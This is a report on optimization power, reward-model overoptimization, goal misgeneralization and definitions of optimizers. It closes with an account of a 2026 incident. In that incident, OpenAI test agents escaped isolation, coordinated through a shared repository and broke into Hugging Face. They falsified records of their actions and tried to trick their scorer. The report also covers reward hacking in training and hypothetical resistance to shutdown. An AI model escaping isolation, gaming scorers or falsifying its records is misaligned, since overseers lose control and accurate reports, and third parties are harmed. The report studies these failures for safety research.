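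The claim that more optimization power means more danger is a strong form of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is a proxy, something a system optimizes in place of what people value. A proxy may track true value well among ordinary outcomes, but optimization selects outcomes that would otherwise be rare, and the proxy may not track true value there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between the two in one set of situations doesn't establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes true value. It also notes that not every proxy turns harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always lower true performance.

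David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways for a proxy to fail, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies them to a program that scores a language model's answers. In regressional failures, the scores contain random errors, so luck probably raised the top answer's score. In extremal failures, a pattern stops holding outside its usual range. For example, longer answers might be better up to a page and worse after that. In causal failures, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial failures, the system manipulates the proxy. Regressional and causal failures mostly waste effort, while extremal and adversarial failures can leave people worse off than if nobody had optimized.

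The number of bits doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. A program that prints alternating ones and zeros scores millions of bits and is harmless. Choosing the best of 16 instructions for a power grid takes only about 5 bits, but could cause a blackout if the proxy used to rank them is wrong about one of them.

### Keeping the best of n answers

The figure of 5 bits comes from best-of-n sampling, the method in Millidge's example, which draws many answers from a language model and keeps the one that a proxy scores highest. The method is simple enough that the amount of optimization it does can be calculated exactly, but two reasonable measures give different results.

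Each answer has a value u, the share of the model's usual answers that score at least as high. An answer in the top 1% has a u of 0.01 or less. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the u of one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers is the one with the smallest u.

Yudkowsky's formula gives that answer log₂(1/u) bits. To find the average, it helps to work with ln(1/u), which for a single random answer follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Light bulbs that fail at random and never wear out have lifetimes like this. The best answer has the largest ln(1/u), so its average is the time until the last of n bulbs fails. With n bulbs burning, the first failure takes 1/n on average. The next takes 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. Adding these up and converting to bits gives

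$$\mathbb{E}[\text{OP}] = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\right)$$

For n = 16 the sum is 3.38, which makes 4.88 bits.

The other measure is the KL divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. The best answer has probability density n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ at u, because any of the n draws could be there and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The original density is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is the average logarithm of the new density:

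$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n(1-u)^{n-1}\log_2\!\left[n(1-u)^{n-1}\right]du = \log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n\ln 2}$$

The second step holds because ln(1 − u) averages −1/n for the best answer. For n = 16, the formula gives 4 − 1.35 = 2.65 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also uses exponential variables to derive this formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

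| Answers drawn | Yudkowsky's bits, on average | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 16.7 | 14.4 |

Part of the gap between the two measures comes from luck. Yudkowsky's formula gives a single random answer 1.44 bits on average, though nothing has selected it, while its KL divergence is zero. For large n, both measures rise by about one bit each time n doubles, and the gap settles at about 2.3 bits. The gap therefore becomes a smaller share of the total as n grows, so the choice of measure matters most when optimization is weak. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With the default distribution first, as in Garrabrant's measure, it is 17.6 bits for n = 16.

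*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can overstate the divergence when samples tie. In its example, a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely. Keeping the best of n samples can at most raise the better answer's probability from 50% to 100%, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

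Both measures describe how strongly answers are selected by their proxy score. If the proxy had nothing to do with quality, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would still average 4.88 bits when ranked by the proxy, but only 1.44 bits when ranked by quality, the same as a random answer.

### Experiments with reward models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model, a proxy for what people want, scores highly.

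To measure how this goes wrong, Gao and colleagues needed the true value of a huge number of answers, and paying people to judge them would have cost too much. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

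The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n gain would peak at d = 2, return to zero at d = 4 and be negative after that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

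Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. A larger language model was no more prone to exploit the proxy, and gold scores for the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the researchers tested only these two sizes, both tiny by today's standards. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

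They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, partly because each training step moves the model away from where the previous step left it. Some changes also increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

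Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, that these methods also overoptimize and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits their results well. In course slides, Lambert describes the same pattern recurring in training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

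Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how much the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

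$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln M\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly ln M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks making things worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it should raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

The fit was very good, though for the smallest proxy a formula using ln M without the square root did almost as well. The exact formula seems less certain than the practical lesson that the safe amount of optimization depends on how much the proxy has learned. No fixed number of bits is therefore a safe limit for every system.

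### How wrong does the objective have to be?

In these experiments the proxies were fairly crude. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a nearly perfect objective would be safe. They define an optimizer as a map Ω that takes three inputs, an amount of power k, a target function g and a starting distribution p over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. It has to satisfy four conditions:

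1. With zero power, the distribution stays the same.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as power increases.
3. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum.
4. The expected value of the target approaches the maximum too.

For targets with an upper and lower limit, conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent. One map that meets all four conditions multiplies the starting probability of each state x by $e^{k g(x)}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

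Cross and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the map above gives these average values for people:

| Power k | Agent with the correct target | Agent that overvalues the crash |
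|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The agent is wrong about a single setting. Cross and colleagues prove that one such mistake can be enough in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so developers would have to rule out disagreement on every one of them.

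Their central theorem covers continuous worlds, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human values f and the agent's target g are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. Before deployment, developers make sure that the two rarely disagree by much:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p_S}\big[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

where x is a state drawn from a sampling distribution $p_S$. However small α and β are, some target passes this test and is still catastrophic, meaning that as power grows, every optimizer drives the expected human value down to its minimum. To build one, take the human function and add a very narrow spike at the worst possible state, so that the target is highest there. A narrow enough spike will satisfy the test.

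Another result applies to agents that care about all the same things people do but trade them off differently. For example, a restaurant agent might value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

These theorems show that bad targets exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spike unnatural. The theorems also concern the limit of unlimited power, and the definition gives no common scale for k, since it allows an optimizer that jumps to the best state at any power above zero. We therefore can't use them to determine how much optimization a real system can do before its results get worse. They do show that a test of average agreement can't guarantee safety, because an optimizer may seek out the states that the test was unlikely to sample.

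Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat what people value as random and ask how much information a proxy needs to contain. In their model, random behaviour is harmless because it achieves little, while a very capable agent with a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless

$$I \ge \frac{D}{p}$$

Here I is the number of bits the proxy contains about what people value, and p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most easily achieved outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become harder to reach by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Dividing by p accounts for the need for backup plans, since most of the safe outcomes a designer could list will turn out to be unattainable.

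If D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, so the requirement is impractical only when the numbers are much more extreme. Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases are that extreme, because describing one safe future for a coding agent could take terabytes. But their basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and people's values are far more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues also analyse outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but they still treat the groups as unrelated to one another.

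They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, no matter how few bits developers can supply, optimizing some proxy with limited pressure does better than the harmless baseline.

### When more optimization keeps helping

Whether true value falls at all depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean has 2 points of extra quality and 2 points of error. Selecting harder therefore always improves the answers on average, but by half as much as it raises their scores.

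Suppose one answer in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it an enormous score regardless of quality. Among 16 answers, the bug appears about 0.16% of the time, so picking the highest-scoring one works well. Among 60,000, it appears 99.8% of the time, and the highest-scoring answer is nearly always of average quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the probability of an error falls quickly enough with its size (light tails), errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value can rise without limit as optimization increases. If large errors are more common (heavy tails), a system can earn an enormous proxy score while doing no better than before, even if its KL divergence from the original model is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, though it only wipes out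 the gains, whereas Cross and colleagues use the word for the worst possible outcome.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but they think the independence assumption fails in practice. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that it fails, because the gold score should never have fallen if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve.

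Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from related mathematics. They distinguish a benign regime, in which optimization keeps helping, a weak one, in which it becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm. The regime depends largely on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. They consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves so much unconstrained. Since nobody can tell in advance when optimization will start to do harm, they want to limit it, for instance by stopping training early or restricting a model's size.

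This claim is stronger than the one Cross and colleagues make, and the evidence for it is weaker. If nobody can measure the errors, we have a reason for caution, but not evidence that the harmful regime is the likely one. It is also hard to decide where the limit should be without measuring the errors. Aouad and colleagues could estimate a limit only because they had a gold model to check against, and no such model exists for what people really want.

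### Limiting selection

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimization with quantilizers, which Taylor introduced in 2016 and Hubinger used as a yardstick for optimization power. If a quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of actions, as ranked by the proxy, in proportion to their default probabilities, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was by default. If harm is never negative, it follows that

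$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{harm}] = \sum_a P_q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P_0(a)\,h(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[\text{harm}]}{q}$$

where h(a) is the harm from action a, and $P_0$ and $P_q$ are its probabilities by default and under the quantilizer. If default actions cause a disaster one time in a billion, picking from the top thousandth raises the risk to at most one in a million, however badly the proxy misjudges that disaster. A system that always takes the top action could make the disaster certain.

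Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A harmful answer can be selected only if it is among the n that the model draws, so keeping the best of 16 makes a harmful answer at most 16 times as likely as in a single draw.

A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on how safe the default behavior is. If programmers leave a security hole in 1% of their code and a quantilizer imitates the top thousandth of their work, the bound on the chance of a security hole exceeds 100%, so it provides no assurance. The bounds also multiply over a long task. A system that picks from the top tenth at each of nine steps could make a particular sequence of actions a billion times as likely as it is by default.

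Limiting selection limits benefits in the same way. If one default action in a million would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth will pick that action at most once in a thousand tries. Picking from the top millionth could select it every time, but would allow a thousand times as much expected harm.

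## Which systems does each definition count as dangerous?

Developers who limit selection are trying to avoid optimizing a flawed proxy too much. Others worry that a network has acquired its own objective, or that an agent will work around people who try to stop it. These worries correspond to different definitions of an optimizer, which apply to different systems. The table gives this report's own classification of the six test systems.

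| System | Small target | Internal search | Movement toward target states | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Ball in a valley | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent with tools | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

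The bottle cap fails Flint's test, because nothing brings spilled water back, but it passes Altair's if the default distribution changes over time.

The ball's score also depends on the default distribution. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 100 patches of the valley by default, it scores about 6.6 bits for coming to rest in the lowest one. If the default already includes gravity, it scores zero bits, because it would have ended up there anyway.

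Neither a switching rule nor a goal clearly predicts the thermostat's behavior better than the other. The thermostat also fails the test from Kenton and colleagues, which requires a system to adapt when its actions have different effects.

Gradient descent is a similar case. "It lowers the loss" predicts its behavior well, but the update rule is an equally short description. If someone reverses the sign of every update before it reaches the weights, gradient descent will keep computing downhill steps while the loss rises, so it doesn't adapt to a change in the effect of its steps.

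The language-model agent has three disputed entries. The whole agent may search, for instance by writing out several plans and comparing them, but evidence about search inside the network is limited. The agent may recover from a broken tool on one task and give up on the next. The goal in its prompt predicts much of its behavior but not all of it, as Arghal and colleagues found using useless keys in their grids.

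### Being an optimizer and being dangerous

The chess engine is the only system with a "yes" in every column, and it is harmless. The language-model agent has the most disputed entries, and it can affect far more of the world than the other five systems. Knowing that a system is an optimizer is therefore little help in judging its danger unless we also know its scope, capability and goal.

*Agents are dangerous*, a short page on the theory of agents, argues that how dangerous an agent is depends on its capabilities and on how well its values match ours. It also argues that agents are more worrying than other optimizers because an agent with a general-purpose search can optimize anything in its model of the world, while a chess engine's model includes only a board.

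The call-centre program that hangs up on callers does harm only because its objective is flawed, its search is strong, and its plan takes effect before a manager can reject it. Changing any one of these might make the program safe, but it would still be an optimizer. A program that doesn't search for anything can also cause a death, for example by misreading an X-ray.

*Inner Alignment*, an unfinished chapter by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) for the AI Safety Atlas textbook, adopts the search definition. It gives two reasons to worry more about a mesa-optimizer than about any other algorithm that training might find: strong optimization can lead to extreme results, and developers have to get two objectives right instead of one. The chapter adds that mesa-optimizers can learn from experience and improve, perhaps even after training. The search definition doesn't imply this, since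 Deep Blue searched on every move but learned nothing from its games while it played.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment risks as those that arise when AI systems pursue goals different from what people intended, and includes goal misgeneralization among the causes. It then ranks harms by severity. Local harms affect particular people or communities, catastrophic ones affect around a tenth of the world's population, and existential ones permanently prevent humanity from recovering its potential. This definition of misalignment doesn't mention search, so it includes a network that follows learned rules towards the wrong goal, even though that network isn't a mesa-optimizer. It doesn't include a mesa-optimizer that searches for ways to meet exactly the right objective.

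### Does the risk require internal search?

Barnett, who argued that humans don't meet the search definition, also thought it leaves out real failures. He preferred the term "malign generalization", which describes cases where a system trained on one objective does something so bad after deployment that the developer would rather it had failed completely. The term applies regardless of how the system computes its actions.

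Shah agreed with Barnett, who had written his post right after the two discussed the topic. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers under the search definition, but he expected them to have this problem anyway. The risk he described is that a system's capabilities might generalize to new situations when its objective doesn't. He used "objective" to mean the goal an observer would attribute to the system under the intentional stance.

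In the discussion that followed, Shah separated three worries. The broadest is that a trained model behaves badly in any way in new situations. The middle one is that the model acts as though it has a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. The narrowest is that it contains an explicit search, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. Shah thought that readers of Hubinger and colleagues' paper came away worrying about the narrowest case, and he wanted them to test their safety proposals against the middle one.

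One of that paper's co-authors said that they usually had the middle case in mind too. But the co-author didn't want to give up theory altogether, because they expected solutions to come from a specific view of how agents work, and "malign generalization" describes a bad result without mentioning goals. Another defender of the search definition suspected that every model worth fearing would search internally, at least as much as humans do. If so, researchers might be able to separate the search from the rest of the network, either by designing the network that way or by using interpretability tools.

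Shah used the argument from remedies against the search-based definition. A developer who relies on a tool for finding objectives in a network's weights may approve a dangerous system because its goal is spread across thousands of learned rules and never shows up as an objective. That argument is a good reason to look for search, since finding it would make the problem easier, but it is no reason to call a system safe when nobody finds any.

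When a commenter asked Barnett for a realistic example of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer, however, he admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately. He argued instead that humans are dangerous, so if humans aren't mesa-optimizers, a system doesn't have to be one to be dangerous. This argument depends on his disputed claim that humans aren't mesa-optimizers.

### Keys, chests and coins

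Barnett did have an example, his game with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Suppose every training level has ten chests and three keys. Keys are scarce, so an agent that picks up every key it sees will do almost as well as one that collects keys only to open chests. If a level instead has three chests and ten keys, the agent should pick up three keys and ignore the rest. If each key takes five moves to reach and a game lasts 50 moves, an agent that collects every key first will run out of time before it opens a chest.

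In the reversed game, Barnett's small network, which just goes to the nearest key, will behave like a system that searches for ways to maximize its number of keys. Under the search definition, only the system that searches is a mesa-optimizer. Under Flint's definition, both may qualify, because each collects all the keys from many starting positions, even if someone moves a key along the way. Describing either system as wanting keys also predicts its behavior briefly and accurately.

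The two systems may behave differently in a less familiar game. Suppose the only way to reach a key is to push a block onto a distant switch. The searching system may work this out if its model of the game covers blocks and switches, whereas the rule "go to the nearest key" will leave the network stuck against a wall. So the example shows that a system can have a wrong goal without search, but not that such a system would stay competent in unfamiliar situations, and the harm Barnett worries about requires both.

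Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. Their best-known test used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level in training, but the experimenters then put it in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way. Agents made this mistake much less often when the coin's position varied in just 2% of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues also tested a version of keys and chests, and their agents collected more keys than they could use.

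"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives a formal definition that doesn't require internal search. It uses Orseau, McGill and Legg's distinction between agents, which pursue goals, and devices, which follow fixed rules for responding to inputs. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and modelling it as an agent predicts its behaviour there better than modelling it as a device. CoinRun is a somewhat awkward example, since a device could also follow the simple rule "keep moving right and avoid obstacles".

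Later experiments found the same pattern in other systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing reward. A language model in the same study learned from examples to ask for the values of unknown letters before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was. Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported an agent that went for the coin in the altered CoinRun levels without any new information about reward, so the failure isn't inevitable even when the training levels leave the goal ambiguous.

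These results meet the request that Barnett couldn't, but only for mild failures. None of them required showing that the network searches. None of these systems did serious harm, so the results don't show whether a system without search could be capable enough to do so.

### The risk argument on Flint's definition

If the risk doesn't depend on search, we need another way to state it. Soon after Flint published *The ground of optimization*, Shah tried to rebuild the argument for AI risk from Flint's definition, in four steps:

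1. A task is an environment together with a set of target states, such as a workshop and the states in which it contains a finished chair.
2. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for those targets. It performs better if the system gets there faster or withstands more disturbances.
3. The more tasks an object can solve, and the more varied they are, the more general its intelligence.
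4. As AI systems become more general, people will use them for more valuable tasks. The systems will also withstand more disturbances, which may include people trying to turn them off. People could then end up with a strong optimizing system for a target they didn't want.

This doesn't involve search or mesa-objectives, which Shah considered an advantage. But he noticed that the second step includes too many systems. An accountant using a spreadsheet program reliably produces correct accounts, so the program seems to solve the task of producing them. He suggested requiring that the system still succeed when the human's actions are disturbed. The spreadsheet program would then no longer qualify, because it won't correct the accountant's entries if they start typing nonsense.

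Behaviour alone doesn't show what a system could do. Shah said he was capable of locking puppies in cages but never would, so an observer would wrongly conclude that he couldn't. He therefore thought each task should come with instructions. Flint similarly suggested studying the whole function that turns a goal into a robot, instead of one robot with one goal. A robot that carries vases needs the destination in its memory, so changing the destination makes it, strictly speaking, a different object.

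Flint also proposed a version of inner alignment that doesn't mention an inner objective. A person trying to get something done already forms an optimizing system with their surroundings. Adding an aligned AI leaves the target states the same and changes only how quickly or reliably the person reaches them. By this standard, the search program that hangs up on callers is misaligned, because it changed the call centre's target from solved problems to short calls.

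Shah couldn't restate some alignment concepts using a definition that mentions only what a system does. Outer alignment, which compares the programmers' wishes with the objective they wrote, has no obvious counterpart, and neither does the question of whether an AI is trying to do what its user wants. Flint agreed that answering this last question probably requires looking inside the AI.

The fourth step needs more support than Shah gave it. A system can withstand many disturbances and still be easy to turn off. A thermostat keeps working despite open windows, cold nights and crowded rooms, but it stops when somebody unplugs it. In the search version of the argument, a capable system might resist shutdown because it compares plans by how well they meet an objective, and plans in which it gets switched off will usually score badly. Flint's definition provides no such reason to expect resistance.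 Developers have to test whether a particular system resists shutdown as it does other disturbances.

### Can a plan be dangerous if nobody wanted it?

The dangerous systems in the arguments so far all pursue something. Veedrac argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that a system can be dangerous without pursuing anything. The essay is mostly a story about a language model that answers questions. The model has no wishes and no memory between runs, and each pass through the network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought.

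A user asks a model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of that code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

If the user had run the program, it might have crashed or ordered too many paperclips. Veedrac also imagines a scenario in which one call to the model identifies poor coordination between the separate pieces and writes code to fix it. Later calls improve on that code until the program becomes a powerful agent that nobody controls. The model wrote the program because it was a good answer to the question, without ever having the goal of being an agent.

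Veedrac expects simple prohibitions to fail for the same reason. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. If it is only allowed to give advice about running a factory, it could help invent self-copying machines, and a single bad instruction to them could be fatal. On this view, great skill at general tasks makes dangerous options available, and an agent is just the usual means of carrying them out.

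The first half of the story is now ordinary, since developers routinely run language models in loops that execute the models' code, without a model having to suggest it. The second half is much less certain, because every step has to work. Veedrac also concedes that nothing in training selected for answers so far beyond the examples the model learned from. Millidge's account of amortized optimization implies that a model that imitates human text should give the sort of answer a person would write. The story is therefore more plausible for models that developers also train to get results than for the pure text predictor it describes.

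One critic of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presents an intuition as an argument, and that it implies agency and optimization power are unrelated, which the critic called false on any reasonable definition. On Yudkowsky's measure, the critic is right that the two are related. A program on a screen scores almost nothing for producing paperclips, and it can score higher only if something executes it. This is compatible with Veedrac's practical point that somebody could examine the model, correctly find no goals in it, and still be in danger from running what it wrote.

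Another exchange about the essay concerned whether highly optimized outputs are dangerous in themselves. One side argued that a measurement accurate to the width of an atom may take extraordinary skill to obtain, but the result is a harmless number on paper. The other side replied that the number is safe mainly because its domain is very narrow and leaves little room for anything unexpected, whereas a plan for getting paperclips can involve almost anything.

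### What a safety researcher would do

A researcher who accepts the search definition will look inside a network for a represented objective and check whether it is the right one. This would be the most informative method if it worked, because it could reveal a wrong objective before the system acted on it. But the researcher may find the wrong search, such as one that works out a square root during a longer calculation. A commenter on Flint's essay warned that much reasoning may consist of small searches like this within a larger process that isn't a search. Even if each small objective were correct, the whole system might still pursue the wrong one.

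Under Flint's definition, the natural way to test a system is to disturb it and see where it goes. An experimenter can undo an agent's work, block its usual route to its goal, or tell it to stop halfway, then note whether it gets back on course and what it does to get there. This works even on a network whose internals nobody can interpret, but it covers only the disturbances the experimenter thinks to try.

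Someone who relies on prediction will look for situations in which the likely goals lead to different actions. One CoinRun level with the coin near the start can distinguish "get the coin" from "reach the end", which a thousand levels with the coin at the end can't do. But it is hard to know which goals to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin only because they already suspected what their agents had learned.

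A researcher who thinks in terms of small targets can limit a system's selection without knowing its goal, by letting the system consider fewer options or giving it less time. The limit has to cover everything that does the selecting. In Veedrac's story, a cap on how long the model can think doesn't limit a program that calls the model thousands of times.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. Roughly 700 went on to take part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come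 from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and written by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Many of the tasks were impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. OpenAI had accidentally run the kind of test that Flint's definition suggests, because it had blocked the intended route and could see afterwards which other routes the agents took.

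Agents seeking internet access got it through the software repository, and later also through a machine that another company's customer was renting. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. The group and its message board may therefore be the best candidate for an optimizing system, and a developer who tested agents one at a time could have missed it. The group couldn't recover from every disruption. Most of the important agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and the attack wound down.

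The number of bits of optimization depends on how we rank outcomes. If we rank them by how much access the agents gained to Hugging Face's systems, the score is very high, because random behaviour would practically never get in. But METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. An observer who measured only their success at that apparent goal would have judged them weak optimizers, because the break-in achieved almost nothing towards it. The agents could already generate the secret strings, but they thought the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any string they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did no such check, so they didn't need to break in.

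Describing the agents as wanting a passing score, by cheating if necessary, predicts much of what they did. It explains why agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task, and why they tried to falsify the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read. Their reluctance to submit strings they knew to be correct is particularly good evidence of a goal, because it depended on what they thought would happen next. But the description doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One reasoned that it wouldn't benefit but that helping would be altruistic, so the description also has to include wanting to help the other agents.

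The two investigations also differ about the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks clues about the scorer mattered more. METR had written reasoning from about 1,300 runs, but it relied heavily on AI agents to read it and warns that those readers made mistakes. Since investigators with this much evidence can disagree about a behavioural objective, a short test is unlikely to identify one.

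Some of the reasoning contains something close to a search. One agent had set a trap that would report, after the agent finished, how the scorer worked. Before submitting its answer, the agent estimated the chance that the trap would spoil its result, weighed this against the likely benefit, and removed the trap. If those written estimates determined the choice, then the agent, counting its written reasoning as part of it, compared two options by how well they served a goal.

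There is much less evidence about the networks themselves. METR worked from messages and transcripts, couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity, and didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI did review the training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. Similar cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

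In this incident, training sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct but the agents learned the wrong goal from it. Other parts of the behaviour look more like misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official collaboration tool, and believes the models extended this to improvised channels where nobody had asked them to cooperate.

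AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and investigators could establish this and describe how it happened without knowing whether any network contained a mesa-objective. Developers therefore can't wait for proof of a mesa-objective before they take precautions. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, so a smaller reasoning budget would probably have reduced the number involved, whether or not the agents had mesa-objectives.

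Several different processes inside the models could have led to this harm. The models may have had a lasting objective, such as getting high scores, or learned habits, such as probing their surroundings whenever they got stuck. They may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, a possibility that METR mentions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. This is evidence against a fixed drive to break into things, but it is consistent with both habits that depend on the setting and an objective of scoring well within whatever rules the model expects someone to enforce.

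An experimenter could try to separate these last two explanations by giving agents the same impossible task and rules, and changing only whether they believe anyone checks for cheating. Agents with an objective of scoring well should cheat more when they expect no check, while agents that act from habit should behave much the same either way.
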